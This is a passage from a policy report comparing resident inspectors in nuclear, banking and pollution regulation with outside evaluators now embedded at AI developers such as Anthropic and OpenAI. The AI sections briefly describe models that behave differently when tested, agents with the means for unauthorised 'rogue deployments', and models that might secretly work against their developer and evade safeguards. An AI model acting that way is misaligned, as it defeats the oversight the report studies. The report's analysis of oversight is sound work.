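OSHA's results came from inspecting workplaces it already knew to be dangerous. When inspectors spread their visits more evenly in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, citations rose but emissions didn't fall, according to Makofske.

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on 960 industrial plants. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such experiments, 481 randomly chosen plants were to get at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year. They then had a two-in-three chance of another in each remaining quarter, for a total of about three a year. The regulator treated the other 479 plants as usual.

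Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators. These plants matter most because they have the most pollution to cut, and because the regulator didn't have the resources to punish every violator.

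The researchers then built a model of how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect and estimated it with data from the experiment. In the model, an inspection that the regulator assigns reduces pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. This figure is less certain than the experimental result because no group of plants received extra inspections chosen by the regulator. It therefore depends on whether the model describes the regulator's behaviour correctly.

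In the American data, the choice of which workplaces to inspect also seems to matter. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to pick the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Picking those with the highest predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Both results are again estimates for hypothetical inspections.

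Both results indicate that targeting is valuable, but only Gujarat's supports giving inspectors discretion. Officials there used their own judgement, while OSHA could have got its improvement from a formula. The support from Gujarat is limited, since Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted.

### Banks with more and less supervision

Bank supervision is closer to embedded oversight than factory inspection is. Supervisors have broad access to a bank's private information, talk to its managers between examinations, and can demand changes even when the bank hasn't broken a specific rule. Regulators usually give the riskiest banks the most attention, so simply comparing banks that get more and less supervision would make supervision look harmful. Two studies avoid this problem by using differences in supervision that arose from geography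 rather than risk.

In September 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. These lenders took deposits and mostly made home loans. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 lenders, and normal supervision didn't return for about two years. The move resulted from a long political campaign and had nothing to do with how the lenders were doing.

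*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered lenders in the district with those elsewhere, which were under the same rules but kept their supervisors. By the end of 1985, the unsupervised lenders had increased the share of their assets in riskier property loans by about 7 percentage points more than the other lenders had. They also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster and made more use of accounting devices that inflated their reported capital.

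Excluding the accounting devices, capital at lenders of this type averaged less than 1 per cent of assets in the mid-1980s, which left very little to absorb losses. Losing a seventh of those additional loans would have wiped out a typical lender's capital.

At the start of 1986, the other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. The additional risk-taking that had followed the supervisors' departure then stopped, even though the visiting staff knew nothing about the individual lenders beforehand. This is the study's most striking result, but it is not conclusive, because oil prices collapsed in early 1986, which might have ended risky property lending in Texas without any supervisors.

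The oil boom is a weaker explanation for the earlier rise. Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which depended on oil about as little as Arkansas did. They also found no increase in risky lending at the district's comparable commercial banks, which had a different supervisor.

The researchers attribute roughly 24 additional failures, costing $5.4 billion, to the loss of supervision. This estimate is rough because a 5 percentage point increase in the chance of failure gives about 24 failures only if it applies to all of the nearly 500 lenders, and the study of risk-taking covered about 170 with federal charters.

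In the Little Rock case, the lenders lost nearly all supervision just after Congress had allowed them into unfamiliar markets. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studies a smaller difference in supervision. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve districts whose borders date from 1913. Each district gives its largest banks extra attention, so a mid-sized bank gets more attention in a district with few large banks than in one with many.

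Records of supervisors' working hours from 2006 to 2014 show that banks among the largest in their district received about twice as many hours as similar banks elsewhere. Hirtle and colleagues matched each of these top banks with two banks of similar size and business that ranked lower in other districts, and followed them from 1991 to 2014. The top banks had about a quarter less of their lending in serious arrears, and their profits fluctuated about 40 per cent less. The differences were largest when the whole industry was in trouble. The top banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

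The main weakness is that the largest bank in a region may be safer for other reasons, such as having first choice of local borrowers. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits to reduce this problem but accept that they can't rule it out. The gap in bad loans was also only borderline statistically significant. The comparison also excludes the giant banks, because no similar bank ranks lower in another district. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets, compared with $2.6 trillion for the largest bank in the country.

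### Presence, frequency and discretion

None of these studies compares a permanent inspector with a visiting one. The hospital study comes closest to showing the hour-by-hour effect of an inspector's presence. Healthcare Dive reported that year-round vigilance at large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths, but scaling up the study's confidence interval in the same way gives a range of about 300 to 7,000. More importantly, the estimate assumes that staff would stay as alert in the fiftieth week as in the first, and constant inspection would probably lose much of its effect. A resident inspector might still do good by noticing faults, but that is a different benefit from the one Barnett and colleagues measured.

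Two other studies, which Hirtle and colleagues cite, suggest that having supervisors nearby helps. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, and separately Hagendorff, Lim and Armitage, found that banks took more risk and made less profit after a local supervisory office closed. But supervisors may also spend fewer hours on a bank after a closure, so these results don't isolate the effect of distance.

The evidence is strongest that some inspection is better than none or almost none, as with OSHA's lottery and the Little Rock move. The evidence is mixed on whether more inspections help an organisation that already gets some. More than doubling the number of inspections did little in Gujarat, but Rezende and Wu found that banks with more frequent mandatory examinations had lower loan losses and higher profits. An extra inspection presumably helps more when the inspector can understand what is wrong and make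 the organisation fix it.

The Little Rock case also hints that overseers' discretion matters. The lenders' examiners mostly checked accounts against the rules, and couldn't question the value of a loan or ask for corrections. Their supervisors could judge loans and managers, and press a lender's board to act. The move removed nearly all the supervisors, while the number of examinations per lender fell by only 28 per cent. That suggests the loss of judgement mattered more than the loss of routine checks. But many of the remaining examinations shrank from several days to less than a day, so Kandrac and Schlusche can't separate the two effects.

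Inspectors with discretion can also go easy on organisations they have come to like or depend on. None of these studies measures that risk for an inspector who works at the same site for years.

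## Do inspectors who stay on site lose their independence?

An inspector who works at one site for years may start to judge it as the company does. This is a form of regulatory capture, the drift of a regulator towards the interests or outlook of those it regulates, and it can happen without bribery. The inspector may hope for a job at the company, or may like the people there and not want to make trouble for them. Inspectors also need staff to explain what they are looking at, so they may be lenient with the company to keep getting that help. A fault that looked alarming in the first month may look normal after three years without a problem.

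Each of these needs a different remedy. For example, banning inspectors from later working for the company doesn't stop them from overlooking faults they have got used to.

### The NRC's safeguards

Early in the NRC's resident inspector programme, a House committee reporting on the agency's funding for the 1979 financial year warned that frequent contact with plant staff would probably make the inspectors less objective. It also asked for a progress report. The NRC responded in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980). It had compared four ways of posting inspectors near reactors, and it accepted that the one it chose, a full-time inspector at each site, carried the greatest risk to objectivity. It expected this option to more than double the time inspectors spent at the plants for about 30 per cent more money.

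To reduce the risk, the NRC picked experienced people, refused to post them to plants run by a recent employer, and limited how long they could stay. Residents couldn't share a car to work with plant employees, ride the company bus or attend the company's social events. The rules covered their families too, which was hard in small towns where the company was a major employer.

Greher and colleagues thought the best protection might be a second resident, which other agencies with resident inspectors had consistently recommended. The NRC added second residents after Three Mile Island, but the junior resident was often new to the agency and poorly placed to challenge the senior one.

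Residents still have to keep some distance from plant staff. The NRC (2022) discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to tell their managers about any existing relationship with plant staff or contractors. Under the NRC's March 2025 manual chapter, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, supervisors should talk to residents several times a week, watch each one at work once a year if they can, and assess their objectivity in the annual performance review.

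Each resident must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. One resident told GAO in the 1980s that this helps because inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean enough, which is hard without seeing other plants. In 2025 the NRC gave itself a red rating, the worst, on its measure of residents' experience at other sites, and blamed that year's government shutdown.

### Longer and longer postings

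The NRC has raised the maximum length of a resident inspector's posting three times since 1978. The table compares each limit with the one to two years that most residents told GAO they needed to get to know a plant.

| From | Longest posting | Share spent learning the plant | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | 33–67% | |
| 1981 | 5 years | 20–40% | Trouble recruiting and keeping residents |
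| 1997 | 7 years | 14–29% | Saving relocation costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | 10–20% | Trouble filling posts |

The seven-year limit in the NRC's 2022 fact sheet is therefore out of date. None of the increases followed a finding that longer postings were harmless, although by 1981 the NRC had concluded that objectivity had not been a problem so far. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) voted for a ten-year limit because having to move every seven years made the job hard to fill, and didn't discuss objectivity. In their September 2025 decision, the commissioners asked staff to assess later how the change had affected recruitment and retention, but not whether residents find less in their ninth year than in their third.

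The case against rotation is that inspectors' knowledge of a plant is lost when they move. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* argued in 1983 that the NRC should encourage moves but not force them. Some residents had told GAO that, after a couple of years, they began to see patterns in faults that had first seemed isolated, and that these patterns pointed to deeper problems. Compulsory moves also make people quit. When the NRC started posting its regional inspectors to plants, the share of reactor inspectors leaving each year rose from 3.5 to 17 per cent.

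But a limit only reduces inspectors' knowledge of a plant if they would otherwise have stayed longer. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, gives figures from when the limit was five years. The average resident had been at their current plant for 1.4 years and the average senior resident for 2.1. If everyone had stayed the full five years, the average would have been about 2.5. In the latest year, 22 per cent of residents left the programme, and 17 of the 39 who left quit the NRC or retired. The NRC was probably losing more knowledge through ordinary turnover than through rotation, and many residents were still learning their plants.

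The NRC also makes limited use of what inspectors learn on long postings. Under its manual, supervisors must make sure that inspectors do not track or chart minor issues. Residents told GAO they had learned to connect these isolated faults, and the early symptoms at Davis-Besse counted as minor.

### What checks on residents have found

Nobody has found much evidence that resident inspectors at nuclear plants lose their objectivity. The NRC's trial in the 1970s produced no clear evidence of it, and in 1983 GAO reported that the agency had not found a significant problem since. By then Canada had kept two inspectors at each of its plants for about 20 years without requiring them to rotate, and its regulator had not identified any cases.

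However, GAO added that the NRC's tests of objectivity were limited. Around 1980, supervisors listened on the telephone for hints such as an inspector saying "my licensee". Under a later manual chapter, supervisors were to treat pronouns as trivial and look for repeated strong language for or against the company. They were also to check whether inspectors verified what the company said, which is a better test. These checks would still miss an inspector who sounds neutral and verifies the facts but is no longer bothered by a fault.

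Some NRC staff were suspicious of the early residents, who they thought might be citing fewer violations than visiting inspectors did. Greher and colleagues replied that residents who got a plant to follow the rules would also have fewer violations to cite. The number of citations therefore can't show whether residents had lost their independence.

Before the NRC raised the limit to ten years, its staff asked other agencies about theirs. NRC's *Benchmarking* reports that the Departments of Energy and Agriculture set no limit for their on-site inspectors, and that the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites abolished its limit in 2022. None of the three was concerned about objectivity. This is weak reassurance, because the weapons-site board had weighed objectivity against keeping its posts filled and decided that staffing mattered more. That decision doesn't show whether its inspectors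 were still objective.

A recent complaint shows how staffing needs can outweigh concerns about independence. An inspector had finished a posting at one reactor site, dealt with the same company for several years in another NRC job, and then become a resident at the company's neighbouring plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) concluded that the posting broke no rule. In 2024, the NRC had changed its guidance to let inspectors return to the same plant, even without a job elsewhere in between, depending on factors such as the availability of other qualified candidates. But a separate manual chapter still set a firm seven-year limit, and the Inspector General warned that the contradiction could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

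The NRC resolved the contradiction by removing the firm limit, as the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported. The later ten-year limit for reactor residents also allows exceptions. The agency is stricter with residents at nuclear fuel factories. Under the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), they normally can't return to the same site, and can move to a neighbouring one only if they would deal with a different company. That condition would probably have ruled out the disputed reactor posting.

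Pressure to go easy on a plant can also come from the inspector's own agency, and moving the inspector to another plant does not relieve it. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a hostile mid-1990s report by a campaign group, cites a 1993 Inspector General's report in which NRC inspectors said the agency discouraged them from finding violations and withheld rewards and promotions from those who did. In 2025 the Inspector General looked into a similar complaint about one supervisor and did not substantiate it.

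### Examiners inside American banks

Banking offers better evidence about capture, because several outsiders and one insider have looked closely at how resident examiners and their managers behave. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest national banks in the United States, has long kept teams of examiners in those banks' offices, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversees much of Wall Street, has too.

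British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. They study the data that banks send, meet managers regularly and visit to examine particular subjects. This arrangement has also failed. After the mortgage lender Northern Rock collapsed in 2007, an internal audit by its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, found that staff had not engaged with the bank enough.

After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little to prevent it. In his 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, Beim described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. Managers wanted consensus, and findings got weaker as they passed through layers of review. One employee told Beim's team that capture had set in within three weeks of starting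 the job. This is only one person's impression, but if it is typical, a five-year limit is far too long to prevent capture.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 with a group of specialists hired to make supervision tougher, and worked in its team at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, examiners had questioned Goldman about a deal that Segarra's boss considered legal but shady, and a colleague worried that pressing the bank would discourage it from disclosing such things in future. The colleague was holding back to protect a source of information, and there was no sign that a promised job or a friendship played a part.

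Segarra said the New York Fed fired her because she refused to soften her conclusion that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed rejected her account and said it had fired her over her performance. A federal court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whose version was true. The recordings cover one team and journalists chose the extracts, so they can't show how common such deference was. They do support the description in Beim's report, which the New York Fed had commissioned.

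GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) examined the OCC's defences against capture and made nine recommendations. The OCC already treated capture as a risk to the whole organisation, moved the lead examiner of each large bank to a different bank every five years, and had other staff review findings before the bank received them. But it had no policy of checking its conflict-of-interest data when choosing examination teams. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019), a summary of the same review, adds that examiners and managers didn't have to record key discussions with bankers, and that the OCC had a policy of deleting some drafts. If a banker talked an examiner out of a criticism, there might be no record of either the conversation or the criticism. GAO was reviewing the OCC's policies, so we can't tell from its report how often this happened.

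### Seeing a problem and acting on it

Examiners can stay alert and still fail to change anything. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2019), federal supervisors had found underlying risks at the big banks that failed in the 2007–2009 crisis, but didn't always act on them.

The same thing happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found that supervisors didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and that when they did identify weaknesses, they didn't do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had also rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, although they had repeatedly noticed poor risk management.

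Barr's review attributes part of the delay to a change in the Federal Reserve's culture. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion, though no written policy required this. Remedies for on-site capture would have made little difference, because the pressure came from the supervisors' own institution and would have affected new and long-serving examiners alike.

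The bank cases are stronger evidence that agencies weaken their inspectors' findings than that inspectors stop finding problems. An overseer that protects its inspectors from pressure from the company but not from their own managers leaves the better-documented problem unaddressed.

The OCC once planned to move its examiners out of the large banks' offices to prevent capture. In late 2017 the agency's new head, Joseph Otting, dropped the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. The larger changes since then have been to how much examiners do and what they focus on. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on banks' procedures and paperwork, and it planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.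 Supporters expect sharper priorities, but weak risk-management procedures were among the things supervisors noticed at Silicon Valley Bank before its losses became obvious.

### Remedies besides rotation

Cooling-off periods address the risk that inspectors will favour a possible future employer. Under US federal law, a senior examiner with continuing responsibility for a bank can't take a job there for a year after leaving the government. It is unclear how much harm such moves do. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly hired regulators as a reward for leniency, we would expect the opposite. Banks may want people who understand the rules when regulators are applying them strictly. But the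 study can't rule out favours by individual examiners.

Agencies could look for such favours by rechecking the work of people who leave for a bank they examined. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, had a similar policy but no process for finding out where its departing examiners were going, according to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020), which summarises a GAO review. The FDIC therefore couldn't reliably tell whose work to recheck.

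Reviewing one issue across several firms helps reveal faults that resident inspectors have got used to, because reviewers see the same thing done differently elsewhere. The Federal Reserve does this when it puts large banks through the same stress test. The best nuclear example is the NRC's 2001 request about cracked nozzles, which led to the discovery at Davis-Besse. Such a review reveals little if every firm has the same weakness and nobody thinks to ask about it.

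Banks examined by two agencies provide the clearest evidence that supervisors differ in leniency. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal supervisors were about twice as likely to downgrade a bank's rating, and state supervisors later partly reversed the downgrades. The paper found little evidence that hopes of a job in banking explained the difference, and more evidence that state supervisors were worried about the local economy. A second agency can therefore expose leniency, but if the two have equal authority, the more lenient one can undo some of the stricter one's work.

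Working off site makes friendship less likely and gives examiners colleagues outside the bank to talk to. It also makes them more dependent on the information the bank chooses to send, and examiners in Segarra's recording held back because they depended on the bank for information. Distance itself may also weaken supervision. Banks took more risk after a local supervisory office closed, although fewer hours of supervision could also explain this.

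Outside reviewers such as GAO and inspectors general can check the inspectors, but they depend on the records they get, so the OCC's unrecorded conversations and deleted drafts were a serious gap. Requiring inspectors to log the concerns they raised, and who decided to drop them, would take little effort and help reviewers detect pressure from the company and from the inspectors' own managers.

### Auditors whom the client pays

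Defenders of resident inspectors can reply that outside auditors have a conflict of interest too, because the company usually chooses and pays them. An auditor who reports too many faults may lose the client.

The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence against residents. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Normally each plant hired its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and their plants cut pollution. Because the researchers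 changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone.

Familiarity seems to affect visiting auditors too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. Both findings are correlations, and factories that get the same auditor again may differ from the rest, but the first is some of the best evidence for rotating individual inspectors.

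Who chooses the inspector matters more for independence than who pays. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but a reactor operator can't replace a strict resident inspector with a more lenient one. A hospital, by contrast, can leave its accreditor, and some accreditors also earn consulting fees from the hospitals they inspect. British bank supervisors use a compromise called a skilled person review, in which an outside firm investigates a bank on the regulator's instructions. The bank usually pays, but the regulator sets the questions and can veto the choice of firm or appoint one itself.

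## What access do outside inspectors have inside AI developers today?

The NRC's resident inspectors can enter a reactor's control room at any hour, and their agency can order the plant to shut down. No outsider has similar powers at a frontier AI developer. The closest arrangement began in October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let six outside evaluators work in its offices. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed to a more limited version in November. Both companies did this voluntarily, and no law requires them to continue.

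The table shows what each arrangement, pledge and law lets an outsider do as of early December 2026.

| | Enter without notice | Stay between audits | See internal models and records | Order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Already on site | Yes, while Anthropic agrees | Yes, much as an employee can | No |
| Assessors at OpenAI | No | For agreed projects | Those OpenAI agrees to show | No |
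| White House accord | No | Not required | Not specified | No |
| Paris Call | No | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No |
| California and New York laws | No | No | Only through the company's reports | No, but the state can seek fines |
| Illinois law | No | No, annual audits from 2028 | As far as the audit requires | Not the auditor |
| EU AI Act | Only for finished products, on EU premises | No | Yes, on formal request | Yes |

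### Tests before release

Until recently, outside access usually meant testing a model shortly before its public release. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with the companies.

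Government testers sometimes get more access than customers do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the UK's AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models without some of their guardrails. It also let the institute read the reasoning traces of its monitoring models, the text these models write while deciding whether a conversation is dangerous. The US body, CAISI, found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, although CAISI had no power to require this.

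AI developers give outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's July 2026 article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders rarely see the contracts, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An evaluator who wants to test the next model therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, much like an auditor whose client can hire someone else.

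Late testing also misses earlier problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model about to be released. By then, the company's own staff may have used the model for months. A final test also shows little about the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as hospital staff may during an inspection. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its point about timing still holds, because a test just before release can't prevent harm from earlier internal use.

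### Access to internal documents

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, has gradually gained access to more than the models it tests. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

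Early in 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a larger review, in which METR tested the companies' internal models and could read the models' reasoning traces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which a model runs without the company's permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR thanked the companies for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had previously had. But the companies kept some control over the evidence. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies could then approve non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which quotes METR's description of the process.

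Outsiders who can read a company's private documents can learn things that its public reports leave out. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold, and the company added that the true speedup might plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

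The public statement was accurate, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. METR needed only the unredacted report to notice this, not staff stationed at Anthropic.

### Six evaluators in Anthropic's offices

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators should have access comparable to an employee's, watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to staff. They could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and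 that nobody had settled how to fund them.

The first team came from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions about safety without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information.

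METR used that right on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, when it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved put the speed-up at about twofold for capabilities on well-specified tasks. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

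That reason is plausible, since rivals could use a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research. But the redactions matter more here than in a report on a mechanical fault such as a stuck valve. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it. Readers can't check which interpretation fits best, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

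METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The OCC's bank examiners lacked this protection, because drafts could disappear without any public sign that they had existed.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest any AI developer has come to having a resident inspector, though it is still very new. Most resident inspectors at nuclear plants told GAO they needed one to two years to get to know a plant, while METR's first report appeared within weeks. Being on site also doesn't guarantee surprise, because METR's staff work on Anthropic's equipment and the company could in principle see which files they open. If METR finds something dangerous, it can tell Anthropic and, within the limits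 on confidential information, the public, but it can't stop a training run.

Besides METR, Anthropic is working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on evaluations. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent and not own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture's main business includes helping companies deploy AI, which gives it a commercial interest in customers trusting the models. Hospital accreditors that sell consulting have a similar problem.

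### OpenAI's fixed-term assessments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessors can see saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on the project. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible.

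The four projects differ in how much freedom they give the assessor. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, until mid-March 2027 if they began at once. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can choose what to search for and which experiments to try, but only within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. The fourth assessor is Transluce.

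OpenAI therefore decides in advance which parts of the company each assessor will examine. An assessor who notices a problem outside the agreed project may need permission to pursue it, whereas a resident inspector at a nuclear plant can follow an odd reading into another building. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked good partners and welcomes their assessments, but argues that these assessments fall short of what Altman promised.

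Apollo accepted unusually detailed publication rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish the finding in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

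A rule like this makes sense because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But staff often know things that no document records. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored an alarm, and nobody had written it down, OpenAI would have to confirm the story before Apollo could publish it. Employees may also be less willing to speak if Apollo has to ask the company about what they said. At a nuclear plant, a worker can take a concern to the resident inspector, and the NRC can act on it without the operator's agreement.

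### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should

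- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this and make sure that problems get fixed.

The outsider's task is narrow. The accord's text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, calls for assessments of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully answer yes about controls that work as the company designed them but are too weak, much as the Davis-Besse nuclear plant stayed within its leak limit while acid ate through the reactor head.

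In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

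None of these dates is a deadline for finishing an audit, and a company can meet the December one just by signing a contract. The published commitments don't specify whether the auditor can see unreleased models, speak to staff alone or come back between audits, so each company can settle these matters with the auditor it has chosen. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has already presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

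If an auditor finds a fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The government gains no power to enforce this. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord leaves open the option of turning the measures into law later.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. A company could keep every commitment in the call without allowing inspectors on site. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.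 The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### What American state laws require

State laws are mandatory, but so far they mostly require reports. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable models, if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

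The law also gives California some information about models that the public can't use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer writes these summaries, and the law gives officials no right to enter and check them. The forged training records at Ranbaxy show the risk of relying on a company's own documents, and California's officials lack the power that investigators had there to arrive a day early.

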